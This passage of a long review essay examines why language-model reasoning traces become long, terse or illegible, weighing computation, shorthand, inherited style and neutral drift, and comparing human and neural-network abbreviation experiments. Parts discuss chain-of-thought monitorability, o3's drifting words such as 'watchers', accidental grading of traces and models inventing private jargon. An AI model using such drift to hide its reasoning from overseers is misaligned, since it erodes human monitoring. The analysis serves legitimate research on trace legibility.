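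But filler does not replace written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth with a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that blank tokens increase what such a network can compute. They let it do more work in parallel, but they don't lengthen the chain of dependent operations, because a blank token brings nothing from the top layer back to the bottom. If the cup problem lies outside TC⁰, as most researchers believe, no polynomial number of blank tokens will let a fixed-depth transformer solve it for long enough series.

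Brauer and colleagues saw the same difference inside DeepSeek V3. With dots, the intermediate values of a system of equations appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The case for traces as computation is therefore strongest for tokens that record a result, which can't be blank tokens such as dots.

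### Why even spreading might stop mattering

In the effort formula for uniform information density, evenness pays only if the exponent $k$ on each unit's surprisal is above 1. A network does the same arithmetic for every token, so nothing in its workload corresponds to such an exponent. With $k = 1$, and $c$ still the fixed amount per unit, the formula becomes

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} s(u_n) + cN = -\log_2 p(u_1, \dots, u_N) + cN.$$

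The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their surprisals add up to the surprisal of the whole trace. For a given trace surprisal, the total now depends only on the number of tokens, however the surprisal is distributed among them. Eight bits split as 2, 2, 2, 2 or as 5, 1, 1, 1 give $8 + 4c$ either way, whereas with $k = 2$ the surprisal terms came to 16 and 28. Strictly speaking, if every token takes the same arithmetic, surprisal shouldn't enter the total at all, which leaves only $cN$.

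A speaker with this penalty on length would use as few tokens as possible. A model may need more tokens because each one gives it another forward pass for computation. To track 50 rearrangements of the cups, it must write out their order about 50 times, however few bits each one carries, unless it can work out several rearrangements in one pass. So the best length depends on how much serial work the problem requires and how much the reward deducts per token.

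People may not differ from networks as much as this derivation suggests. *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?* (2024) cites strong later evidence, from a team that included Meister and colleagues, that human reading effort is proportional to surprisal. Those researchers had earlier found clearer signs of an exponent above 1 in people's judgments of whether a sentence is acceptable than in their reading times. If $k$ is 1 for human readers too, the evenness of human language has some other cause, which might or might not apply to traces.

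The premise about networks also needs testing, since equal arithmetic doesn't guarantee equal reliability. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden text was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable, though the procedure was identical. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in o1, an OpenAI model trained for reasoning, which was less accurate on improbable material and also wrote more reasoning tokens. Surprisal can therefore increase total computation indirectly, because the model may write a longer trace to deal with a surprising passage, even though each token takes no more arithmetic.

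By contrast, *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) reports that perplexity did not reliably predict how well models did on logic problems in which nonsense words replaced ordinary ones. The nonsense words raised perplexity from about 10 to about 30. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprisal in bits, so average surprisal rose from about 3.3 to 4.9 bits per token.

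Spreading surprisal evenly across tokens helps only if the risk of a misreading rises faster than in proportion to surprisal, so that a token's tenth bit adds more risk than its second. If every bit added the same risk, moving bits from one token to another would leave the expected number of misreadings unchanged. Comparing probable with improbable text can't show that the risk rises faster than in proportion. McCoy and colleagues also set the tasks themselves, whereas a model draws the tokens of a trace from its own probabilities, so very surprising ones are rare. The premise that surprising tokens are no harder for the model is probably wrong about accuracy, but these experiments don't show that it is wrong in the way evenness requires.

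### A message to later passes

The claim that a trace has "no listener" is hard to take literally, because every later pass reads the trace. To work out the 31st ordering of the cups, the network needs the 30th, which it reads from the token it wrote. The trace looks like a message from the model to itself at a later step.

The proofs depend on using the trace as memory. One way to show how much a transformer can compute is to have it imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has nowhere to keep the tape, so it records the machine's steps in the trace. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, it adds up the machine's past movements to find the current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol it recorded then.

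A message doesn't need words, though. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to reason in new tokens that initially had no meaning. In one stage of training, they prevented the answer from attending to a solution written in words, so anything useful in the solution had to reach the answer through the positions of the new tokens. The trained models performed comparably with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens.

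So the objection is right, and Gwak and colleagues' argument holds only for an outside audience. The model does read its own trace, but that restores only part of the efficiency theories. Later passes depend on the trace's content and can return to any part of it that the network still attends to. This is a reason for the trace to record the 30th order correctly, but not for its tokens to have similar surprisal.

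A model reading its own trace has limits, which Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) model in *Reasoning About Reasoning* by cutting the text at an arbitrary point. The text before the cut can influence the next token only through a summary of a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of individual tokens. They prove that a model under this restriction needs a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to $n$ to decide whether a string of $n$ binary digits has more ones than zeros. In their experiments, the number of tokens GPT-5.2 used on such problems grew roughly in proportion to the length of the input, and models did much worse when the token limit was too low. Running totals help under this restriction because they put everything the next step needs into a few tokens. This makes some repetition useful, even though a model could drop it if it were only trying to be brief.

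### Seventeen bits of room and about one in use

One of the model families in *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, so a token's identity can carry at most $\log_2 151{,}669 \approx 17.2$ bits to the next pass. Zhao and colleagues measured an average entropy of 1.27 bits per token in traces, excluding the most common phrases, which is about 7% of that maximum.

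If such a trace were only a message, most of its length would be wasted. At 1.27 bits per token, 10,000 tokens carry 12,700 bits, which would fit into about 740 tokens at the full rate. But the model would then make only 740 forward passes instead of 10,000. Whether it could still solve the problem depends on how much of that computation it needed, which the entropy figure doesn't measure.

The comparison also leaves out a second channel, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's main store, which holds 890 bytes (7,120 bits) per token. Later passes can read this data too, but they can't feed it back in at the bottom layer, which is why the narrow channel of written tokens matters so much for serial work.

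Low entropy doesn't show that a token is useless. Entropy measures how uncertain the network is about the next token after the pass that produces it. The last order of the cups and the next rearrangement determine each new order, so a competent model would write every one with almost no entropy. If someone deleted the 30th order, the next pass would have to work it out again from an earlier one. In the proof by Li and colleagues, the model always writes its most probable token, so the question determines the entire trace. An observer with unlimited computing power who knew the model and the question would learn nothing from reading the trace, yet the model can't reach the answer without writing it.

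*The Perplexity Paradox* (2026), which is about shortening prompts, draws the same distinction between how predictable a word is and how much it matters to the task. Some predictable tokens are padding, however. Gwak and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers altered or removed many intermediate steps without changing the model's final answer. Removing a token and checking whether the answer changes is a far better test of its usefulness than measuring its entropy.

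### Mistakes as noise

A trace has almost no transmission noise, but the model makes mistakes, and later steps build on them. If a solution has 20 steps and each is right 95% of the time, all 20 are right only 36% of the time. If a check after each step finds and repairs four out of five mistakes, each step is right 99% of the time, and the whole solution is right 82% of the time.

Checks use tokens, so they are worthwhile only if the model errs often enough. Suppose the solution takes 1,000 tokens without checks and 1,400 with them, under the simple length penalty of 0.0001 per token for correct answers. The checks raise the average reward from 0.32 to 0.70. If each step were already right 99.9% of the time, the same checks would lower the average reward from 0.88 to 0.86. Redundancy can therefore raise a model's reward even if nothing else reads the trace, but only on problems the model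 finds hard.

The comparison with noise fits plain repetition less well. Saying a word three times on a bad line works because the noise affects each copy separately. If each copy gets through 90% of the time, at least two of the three get through 97% of the time. A model's attempts share the same parameters and earlier text, so they tend to fail together, and copying out a wrong line repeats the mistake. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum of two facts wrong, Brauer and colleagues could usually still find both facts in its internal numbers, but not their sum. Repeating the facts would have helped little in those cases, but another attempt at the addition, preferably by a different method, might have helped.

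Zhao and colleagues found more phrases of recovery and verification in correct traces, and more repeated hedging and unanswered objections in incorrect ones. This fits the idea that checking helps a model reach the right answer, while repetition alone does not. The evidence is weak because an easier problem could produce both a successful check and a right answer.

### Predictions for length, density and wording

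If traces are mainly computation, their length should increase with the number of dependent steps in a problem. Two questions with equally long answers should get traces of very different lengths if one needs 5 steps and the other 50. Models that can do more in a single pass should write less, which is how OpenAI explains the short traces of GPT-6 Astra.

On the computation view, a length penalty should first remove tokens that don't help produce the answer and then start to reduce accuracy, especially on long serial problems. On the shorthand view, denser wording would preserve accuracy at that point. If an experimenter replaced the written steps with the same number of dots, the computation view predicts that accuracy should partly survive on problems whose parts a network can handle in parallel and collapse on problems like the cups.

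On this view, no particular number of bits per token should be preferred. Entropy should rise and fall with the phases of the work, as Gwak and colleagues report for correct traces, and training a model to spread it evenly shouldn't improve its answers. The view also gives no reason to expect long words to lose letters. Even a phrase of several tokens needn't get shorter if the network uses the extra positions for computation, but if it doesn't use them, a length penalty would favour a shorter form.

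The exact wording of a trace should matter little as long as later passes can recover each result. Rewriting the trace in different words with the same number of tokens should leave accuracy about the same, if the model has learned both wordings equally well. On this view, there is therefore no pressure on a model to invent a private vocabulary or to stay readable.

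## The views that traces inherit human style or drift without purpose

There are two views of what determines a trace's wording when the model's reward doesn't depend on it, and neither predicts that traces will become steadily more efficient. On the inheritance view, the model imitates a style it learned from human text or older models' traces. On the drift view, the model starts with such a style, but its use of words changes without direction during reinforcement learning because nothing fixes their meanings.

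The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn favours the view that traces inherit human style, as does nostalgebraist, who wrote *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026). 1a3orn's *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025) sorts the possible causes of odd traces into six kinds. The main advocate of the view that traces drift without purpose is Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for scheming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied OpenAI's model o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) and report that a few words, such as "watchers", changed meaning during training.

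### A style learned from other writers

Pretraining text includes forum posts, worked homework and hurried notes, with missing verbs, clipped words and no spaces after commas. A model that starts to write this way halfway through a long trace may be imitating a person who has stopped bothering with full sentences. The traces of DeepSeek-V3.2 get terser as they go on, and some of their abbreviations save no tokens. Imitation of hurried notes would explain those abbreviations, whereas an effort to save tokens would not.

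Spelling mistakes are a clearer clue. One trace contained the nonsensical Chinese phrase 也不知到 where the context called for 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The final characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*, so someone who types Chinese by pronunciation can easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't type this way, so it most likely learned the mistake from people who do.

After learning from human text, a model can also pick up style from earlier models. Before reinforcement learning, developers often put a model through midtraining, which can include traces from its predecessors, so odd habits can pass from one model to the next. Supporters of the inheritance view suspect that OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models partly on traces from o3, which would explain why they share some of o3's strange vocabulary. 1a3orn cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning then mostly magnifies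 patterns already in the model.

A commenter on 1a3orn's essay points out that common training algorithms also hold a model near its starting point by penalizing it for straying far from its original probabilities. This penalty doesn't guarantee readable traces. The commenter compares the traces to a simulated moon lander that keeps firing its rockets at random after landing because it isn't penalized for staying close to its original random behaviour.

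1a3orn also doubts that a model would gain much from private meanings. A reader had suggested that the choice between "a robust plan" and "a reasonable plan" could carry hidden information from one step to the next. 1a3orn replies that the two phrases already mean different things, so a model that needs the distinction can use their ordinary meanings. This is a good argument against a deliberate code, but it doesn't rule out a change of meaning that brings no benefit.

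Both writers claim that the ability to solve problems currently puts little constraint on legibility, so how traces read depends on the starting style and on messy details of the training. Neither claims that models end up with polished English if developers leave them alone.

### Meanings that nothing holds in place

The drift argument starts from the fact that outcome-based training credits every token of a successful output, including words that had nothing to do with the answer. 1a3orn lists this as a possible cause of strange traces and compares it to an athlete who happens to win in red socks and then wears them to every important game.

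Suppose a model writes 16 outputs for a question and gets 8 of them right. Four of the outputs happen to contain an odd word that has no effect on the answer. If two of those four are correct and two are wrong, the training update's pushes on the word cancel out. The chance of an exactly even split is 43%, so in the other 57% of such groups, the update makes the word slightly more or less common. The pushes average zero over many groups, but their sum follows a random walk, so its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps.

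This explains how a useless word can spread, but explaining a change of meaning takes one more step. Suppose a model sometimes uses "watchers" for the people in a story and sometimes for whatever is scoring its answer. The reward doesn't favour either use, and the model uses the same parameters to write and read the word, so one use can become more common without causing confusion.

Training sometimes reinforces gibberish. In the discussion of 1a3orn's essay, Schoen quotes a Meta report on a code-writing model. According to the report, gibberish usually lowers the reward, so it becomes rarer at the start of reinforcement learning. It can become more common later, when some outputs that contain it succeed and training reinforces them.

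Defenders of the drift view expect the language of traces to change gradually, like the notes a person types on a phone in a personal style that evolves over years until nobody else can read it. They think this happens by default whenever training rewards outcomes and developers take no specific steps to prevent it. They therefore infer that if a heavily trained model still writes friendly, readable English in its traces, somebody probably applied pressure to those traces, on purpose or by accident. This inference is the most disputed part of the view.

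### Random change in isolated languages

1a3orn compares drift to the language of people isolated on an island for four centuries. Their speech will probably change, but it needn't become better suited to the island.

Linguists can describe this kind of change with a neutral model, an idea from population genetics in which no variant has an advantage over another. Suppose a community uses two words for the same thing, and one of them has a share $p$ of all uses. In each round, people produce $N$ new uses, and each copies an earlier use at random. The expected share in the next round is still $p$, but the actual share varies around it with a standard deviation of

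$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

A word with a 20% share typically gains or loses about 4 percentage points per round by chance if there are 100 uses per round, and about 0.4 points if there are 10,000. Language therefore drifts faster in small communities. Eventually, one word disappears by chance. The probability that a word takes over completely equals its starting share, so a word with 20% of the uses takes over one time in five.

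Drift and the shorthand view predict different average word lengths. Suppose the common word, with 80% of uses, is one token long and the rarer word is two. The average length is then $0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.2 \cdot 2 = 1.2$ tokens. If many isolated communities started this way, drift would leave 80% of them with the short word and 20% with the long one, so the average across communities would still be 1.2. Drift can lengthen or shorten speech in any one community, but it has no tendency to shorten it overall. The shorthand view predicts that the short word will win far more often than its starting share.

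Drift can also make a trace much longer. When a user asked o3 to interpret a string of its own odd words, its trace repeated one 14-word phrase 14 times in a row. This repetition is clearly not abbreviation, and a length penalty would discourage it.

With a length penalty, forms of different lengths are no longer strictly neutral, but the effect of a small saving, like that of the label in the earlier example, can take a very large number of outputs to distinguish from chance. Over shorter periods of training, luck would affect which form spreads more than length would. Drift and shorthand can therefore occur in the same model, with drift dominating where savings are small or the reward is noisy.

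A model's traces can drift even though the model has to understand them, just as human languages change even though speakers have to understand each other. Language Hat's *On Thinkish* quotes an essay on reasoning traces which notes that Old English became unrecognizable in a thousand years despite strong pressure on speakers to be understood. Each generation had to understand its parents, but not its distant ancestors. Similarly, each version of a model has to read the traces it writes now, but not the ones it wrote ten thousand updates ago. A penalty for straying from the starting model works against this drift.

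1a3orn reasons that if traces change only through neutral drift, forcing a model to write ordinary language should not hurt its performance. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward did hurt performance, so drift probably doesn't fully explain why R1 mixes languages. However, the loss was small, and adding any second goal to a reward can reduce performance on the first.

### The exchange over the evidence

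In the first half of 2026, the two sides argued at length about what real traces show, and much of the argument was about DeepSeek-R1. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), by a researcher who writes as Jozdien, reported that the open models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their traces before giving perfectly coherent answers. It found the traces of Anthropic's Claude models more legible. The illegible traces gave the drift side valuable evidence from outside OpenAI.

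nostalgebraist suspected the company that hosted R1 for the experiment. A badly configured server can make an open model lapse into what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", in its answers as well as its traces. The test was to run Jozdien's code again with a different host, on the same 100 difficult science questions with three outputs each, and to have GPT-4o grade the traces as before.

| | Original host | New host |
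|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from the new host scored above 5 for illegibility. On the questions where the original traces were least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new host's. The gibberish apparently came from a damaged deployment of R1, not from its training. Jozdien replied to nostalgebraist that this was convincing and accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but thought other evidence still supported Schoen's position.

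Critics then asked what the drift view rules out. Its defenders count illegible traces as drift, but when traces are legible they suspect hidden pressure, which outsiders can seldom check. Since the view can accommodate both results, neither supports it. R1, for example, was cited first for its illegible traces and later as a model that DeepSeek had deliberately made readable.

The defenders replied that their claim is about training without countermeasures, so the proper test is R1-Zero, whose traces are hard to read, rather than R1. By this reasoning, it would count against the view if a model trained for a long time on outcomes alone kept using words with their usual meanings. Finished commercial models can't test this prediction unless their developers disclose how they treated the traces.

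Hidden pressure on traces is reasonable to suspect. Anthropic has said that it directly supervised traces in its models before Claude 4.5, and it trained later models on traces from those earlier ones. The grader also accidentally received traces from several recent Claude models in some training episodes. OpenAI has also graded traces by accident, but concluded that this probably did not substantially affect how well people could monitor the models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence largely reassuring.

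But pressure on a trace doesn't always improve it. After reinforcement learning, o3 went through safety training that included practice on example traces. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* reports that Schoen, who has seen o3's traces from several stages, considers this practice the most likely reason they became harder to read. The long runs of repeated words, the most notorious feature of o3's traces, are therefore poor evidence for what outcome-based reward does by itself. The inference from readable traces to hidden pressure is also weaker, since pressure can evidently make traces harder to read.

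Drift supporters complained in turn that inheritance supporters blame poor training for every counterexample. Inheritance supporters attributed o3's style to a flawed set-up and R1's to a bad server. When OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex began to mix far more foreign words into its reasoning than GPT-5 had, they could call that a quirk of one company. Each explanation came after the observation and relied on a guess about private training methods. The complaint is partly fair, because "a good starting style" is about as hard to observe from outside as "hidden pressure". The explanation for R1 is an exception, since it led to an experiment that could have proved it wrong.

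Supporters of the inheritance view replied that o3 and its successors count as one piece of evidence because they probably share an ancestry. Before changing their minds, they wanted to see strange traces from a model unrelated to o3, or records of which models' traces had been put under pressure. One of them also said it would be surprising if Claude's traces ever became as illegible as o3's.

Claude has since moved some way in that direction. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) calls Mythos 5's reasoning text "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, by the blogger Belshaw, quotes a passage from the card about illegible reasoning in a few training environments. Over long attempts at a task, the model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis, and it usually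 returned to a normal style shortly before it answered or used a tool.

Belshaw leans towards calling this compression. The sample, which seems to come from a card puzzle, contains clipped labels for columns and cards, but it also has hyphens between nearly all its words, rows of skulls and a drawn-out scream, none of which shortens the text. A frustrated person might well write out a scream in their notes, so parts of the style could be inherited from human writing. Still, these oddities appeared during reinforcement learning, in a family of models that had started from unusually readable traces. That counts against the idea that a good starting style is enough to keep traces readable, at least on very long tasks.

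### Where the two views differ

On the inheritance view, a model's abbreviations should look like those of human note-takers, with dropped articles and clipped nouns, whether or not they save tokens. On the drift view, the typical change is that an ordinary word gains a new use, regardless of its length. Both views predict that a stronger length penalty won't reliably produce more abbreviations, whereas the shorthand view requires that it does.

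The two views also imply different trends in surprisal per token, measured with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. If the trained model only selects a style that the frozen copy had already learned, surprisal should settle near the level of rough human notes. If meanings drift, surprisal should tend to rise as training continues, without a matching fall in tokens per solved problem. Repetition complicates the measurement because the frozen copy can predict the rest by the fourth copy of a phrase, so surprisal drops even though the trace has become stranger.

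Neither view gives a reason to expect traces to spread information evenly. 1a3orn suggests that words that contribute to the reasoning should follow a version of the rank-frequency law, while meaningless filler need not. But random copying with an occasional new word can also produce a few very common words and many rare ones, which weakens this as a test of whether the words are meaningful.

The two views differ most clearly in when and how they predict the style will change. Inheritance predicts a large shift when developers change the traces used in midtraining, and much smaller shifts during reinforcement learning. Drift predicts gradual movement throughout reinforcement learning. If two runs have the same starting model and rewards but different random draws, drift predicts that they will develop different odd vocabularies, while inheritance predicts that they will end up sounding alike.

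When a developer trains a new model on an old model's traces, the new model inherits the words that drifted in the old one as part of its style, so both views imply that the oddities will persist. Most current models were trained this way, so the best test would be a training run that starts from a model with no earlier reasoning traces in its training data, with samples saved along the way.

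## When people and neural networks shorten a code

The views described so far differ on what would make a model shorten its traces and what would stop it. In conversation the possible causes are hard to separate, because speaking always takes effort and there is nearly always a listener. Experimenters can remove the effort, the listener or both, and have done so with people who learned tiny artificial languages and with pairs of neural networks that had to invent a code. The results are relevant to traces because a length penalty can act on a model as effort does on a speaker, even though the model has no one else to write for.

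### Two plants and three names

*Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort* (Kanwal, Smith and colleagues, 2017) tested Zipf's explanation on 124 people recruited online. The participants learned names for two alien plants. They saw one plant 24 times during training and the other 8 times. Each plant appeared half the time with its own seven-letter name, "zopekil" or "zopudon", and half the time with the three-letter name "zop", which was quicker but ambiguous because both plants shared it.

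Next, the participants used the names. In the main condition they played in pairs. One player saw a plant, chose its long or short name, and sent it by holding down the mouse button while the letters appeared 1.2 seconds apart. The partner guessed which plant it was, and both players then learned whether the guess was right. The pair with the best combination of speed and accuracy would win a bonus.

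The other three conditions removed one or both of these pressures. Some pairs could send either name instantly, so only accuracy mattered. Some people played alone against the clock, with nobody to read the names, so only speed mattered. The rest played alone and could enter either name instantly.

In every condition, the common plant came up three times as often as the rare one. Using the long names for both plants takes 7 letters per message. Using "zop" for just the rare plant lowers the average to 6 letters, and using it for just the common plant lowers it to 4. Calling both plants "zop" takes 3 letters, but then the partner's best strategy is to always guess the common plant, which is right 75% of the time.

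The table gives the probability that a typical participant chose "zop" in the second half of the game, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| What mattered | "zop" for the common plant | "zop" for the rare plant |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and accuracy | 89% | 13% |
| Accuracy only | under 1% | under 1% |
| Speed only | 98% | 98% |
| Neither | 30% | 10% |

The law of abbreviation appeared at full strength only when both pressures were present. People kept the long names when only accuracy mattered, and called everything "zop" when only speed mattered, just as a sender without a reader needs only one symbol in the coding example. They showed a weaker tendency towards the law when neither pressure applied. Kanwal and colleagues suggest that people may bring some concern for accuracy and efficiency to any task involving language.

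As the game went on, the players shortened the common plant's name to "zop" but kept the long name for the rare one, because "zop" was already taken. Some players said afterwards that "zop" had become the plant's name, while others still thought of it as an abbreviation. In a natural language, the full form can eventually disappear, as "omnibus" did when "bus" replaced it. Similarly, a new model trained on an older model's clipped traces could learn a short form without having seen the full one.

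Even under both pressures, about 14 of the 40 players did not settle on the best scheme. A few consistently gave the short name to the rare plant. Kanwal and colleagues think that these players had understood each other that way early in the game, and that switching would have led to wrong guesses. *Zipf's law of abbreviation and common ground* (Kuek and Ferdinand, 2021) likewise reports that past success in communicating makes it harder to improve a code. A model starts reinforcement learning with English, a code that already works, so a shorter code has to save enough to make up for the mistakes made during the change.

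### The monkey at the typewriter

The experiment also helps to answer the random-typing objection, which the psychologist George Miller raised against Zipf in 1957. Suppose a monkey hits the space bar with probability $q$ and otherwise hits one of $m$ letter keys at random. The probability that a word is one particular string of $k$ letters is then

$$\frac{q(1-q)^{k-1}}{m^k}.$$

In random text with 26 equally likely letters and a probability $q$ of 0.2 that the next character is a space, each extra letter makes a particular word 32.5 times rarer. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (Berman, 2025) derives the formula and proposes random text as a baseline for the token statistics of language models.

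In *Miller's monkey updated*, Caplan, Kodner and Yang (2020) used a more realistic version of the random-typing model. Their program strings speech sounds together in the proportions found in a real language, so its words are pronounceable, and it assigns meanings to them without regard to efficiency. They mainly challenged a related claim, that ambiguous words tend to be short and frequent because this makes communication efficient. The random vocabularies showed the same correlations as English, Dutch and German.

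They then started a version of the program with the English vocabulary of 1900 and let it add words. Its new words averaged 5.86 speech sounds, compared with 7.23 for those English actually gained. By this measure, the program was more efficient than English speakers, although it had no speaker, listener or effort to save. Caplan and colleagues conclude that correlations cannot settle the question and call for direct evidence about the mechanisms.

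The plant experiment is evidence of that kind. The frequencies and available names were identical in all four conditions, so a purely statistical process should have produced the same pattern in each. Only the pressures differed, and the pattern changed with them. The experiment is tiny, with two meanings and three names. It shows that people can produce the law by balancing effort against clarity, but not that English acquired its short words this way.

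Speakers sometimes shorten words with little regard for what the listener needs. Caplan and colleagues cite the sociolinguist William Labov on English speakers who drop the final consonant of "walked". That consonant is the only mark of the past in "I walked home", whereas in "I have walked home" the tense is also marked by "have". Speakers drop it equally often in both cases. Labov found other changes that preserved a distinction, such as a new vowel in the French plural article when the old ending disappeared, but he thought linguists had overestimated the importance of such changes.

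For reasoning traces, the equivalent of the plant experiment would be to train the same model twice, once with a length penalty and once without. This comparison matters most for the shorthand view.

### Messages to oneself

People also shorten descriptions when they can say anything they like. Kanwal and colleagues review experiments from 1964 and 1986 in which one person repeatedly described abstract shapes so that a partner could pick them out. The more often a shape came up, the shorter its description became. One description started as "upsidedown martini glass in a wire stand" and ended as "martini". But descriptions shortened only when the partner gave positive feedback during the task. A model gets no such feedback while it writes a trace, which might seem to count against the shorthand view.

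The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave a reason to expect the opposite. In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), he held that inner speech, the silent speech people address to themselves, is heavily abbreviated. Speakers can leave out whatever the listener already knows. For example, if several people are waiting for the same tram, one can say "coming" without naming the tram. People talking to themselves always know the topic, so their inner speech can drop the subject of a sentence and keep only the new part.

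Later research has found that some inner speech is as condensed as Vygotsky thought, but some has the tone, accent and pitch of speech aloud, and some goes back and forth like a conversation. Inner speech is a subjective experience, so nobody can count its words directly. Written messages to oneself are easier to study, and they are more like reasoning traces because the writer reads them back.

In 1968, Robert Krauss, P. S. Vivekananthan and Sidney Weinheimer asked people to name colours, either for their own later use or for somebody else. The main result concerned how well people understood the names, rather than how long the names were. People later matched names to colours best when the names were their own, less well with names that others had written for an audience, and worst with names that others had written for their own use.

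Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss found the same order in 1989 with descriptions of abstract figures, and this time the descriptions people wrote for themselves were clearly shorter than those written for others. They also relied more on what a figure reminded the writer of, while descriptions for others spelled out its parts.

Simon Garrod and colleagues got a different result in 2007 with a drawing game like Pictionary, in which people drew the same concepts again and again. When a partner gave feedback, the drawings lost detail and turned into simple symbols. Without feedback, they did not become simpler, so repetition alone was not enough.

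These results are compatible. The people who drew without feedback were drawing for somebody else and couldn't find out how much that person understood, so they had good reason to keep the detail. Fussell and Krauss's participants were writing for themselves, so they knew their reader well from the start. Both results make sense if people cut whatever they are confident the reader can restore. That confidence can come from a partner's feedback or from being the reader.

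On this account, a model writing for itself can be brief without a partner. It also has less to reconstruct than a person who returns to a note weeks later, because the question is still in its context. Its only feedback on wording is a training reward for the whole output, which is much noisier than a partner's nod.

Fussell and Krauss measured how short people's messages to themselves are, and Garrod and colleagues measured whether messages to others get shorter with repetition. Neither experiment shows whether messages to oneself also get shorter with repetition, which is what the shorthand view predicts for a model in training.

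### Networks that choose the longest words

Experiments with neural networks can remove the human habits as well. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained two networks, a speaker and a listener, to play a game. The speaker receives one of 1,000 inputs and sends a string of symbols that have no meaning at the start. The listener has to identify the input from this message. Training adjusts both networks to make the listener more accurate, and neither has had any exposure to human language.

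The inputs follow the same kind of skewed distribution as words. The most common one comes up in 13% of rounds, and the rarest comes up 1,000 times less often. In the setting closest to human language, there are 40 symbols, one of which ends the message, and a message can be at most 30 symbols long. Two ordinary symbols and an end mark would be enough to tell all the inputs apart, since they allow 39 × 39 = 1,521 different messages. An optimal code, which gives the shortest messages to the most common inputs, averages 2.29 symbols per message, counting the end mark.

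The networks' messages averaged 29.4 symbols, almost the maximum, and the most common inputs got the longest messages, the reverse of the law of abbreviation. The same reversal appeared with alphabets of 5 and 10 symbols. With 1,000 symbols, nearly every message was as long as possible, so length had no clear relation to frequency.

The speaker faced no penalty for long messages, which helped the listener. Chaabouni and colleagues showed this by giving different codes to untrained listeners and measuring how far apart the messages were in the numbers the listener computes from them. Messages that are further apart are easier to distinguish. The networks' own long messages were the furthest apart, and English words were much closer together.

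An untrained speaker chooses symbols at random, like Miller's monkey. If the alphabet is small and no two inputs may share a message, this random typing produces the law of abbreviation without any communication. Training the speaker to communicate successfully then removes the pattern, because the listener's advantage from long messages outweighs everything else.

Adding a fixed penalty for every symbol reversed the outcome. The average message length fell to 7.22 symbols, and common inputs now got shorter messages. But the networks learned more slowly, and fewer runs succeeded. When the penalty was too high, the networks could not learn to communicate at all. This fits Zipf's idea of two competing pressures, and the networks that failed resemble the people who called both plants "zop".

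### A lazy speaker and an impatient listener

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, tested which symbols in these long messages mattered by replacing each one with a random symbol and checking whether the listener still identified the right input. Only 11% of the symbols made a difference, an average of 3.33 per message, and all of them were near the end. With the other symbols removed, the messages followed the law of abbreviation and were close to an optimal code.

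They then changed both networks. The "lazy" speaker loses reward for each symbol, but very little until the pair communicates well. The penalty per symbol is the accuracy raised to the 45th power, divided by 10. It is 0.0009 at 90% accuracy and 0.064 at 99%, about 73 times as much. The delay lets the networks explore long messages first. If the penalty comes too early, they get stuck with a poor code.

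The "impatient" listener has to guess the input after every symbol instead of waiting for the end of the message. Training reduces its average loss over all these guesses, which rewards messages that identify the input early. The informative symbols therefore move from the end of the message to the beginning.

With both changes, messages were about as short as human words. The table compares the lengths of codes for 1,000 meanings, weighted by how often each meaning occurs. The networks and the random typing had an alphabet of 40 symbols and a limit of 30 symbols per message. The human figure is an average, in letters, for English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish.

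| Code | Average length | Common meanings get |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal code | 2.29 | shorter messages |
| Four human languages | 3.55 | shorter messages |
| Lazy speaker, impatient listener | 3.78 | shorter messages |
| Fixed cost per symbol, ordinary listener | 7.22 | shorter messages |
| Random typing | 21.30 | no clear pattern |
| No cost, ordinary listener | 29.40 | longer messages |

Rita and colleagues also tried each change alone. With an impatient listener and no penalty on length, the common inputs did get shorter messages, but the typical length stayed at around 20 symbols. This is probably because the listener's loss is averaged over the symbols in the message. If the loss is 4 after the first symbol and zero after every later one, a message of two symbols has an average loss of 2, and a message of 20 symbols has an average loss of only 0.2. The speaker can therefore lower the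 loss by identifying the input early, but not by ending the message at that point.

With a lazy speaker and an ordinary listener, messages stayed close to the maximum length. All the information was at the end, so shortening a message lowered accuracy, which switched off the penalty on length. Rita and colleagues conclude that an efficient code needs constraints on both the speaker and the listener.

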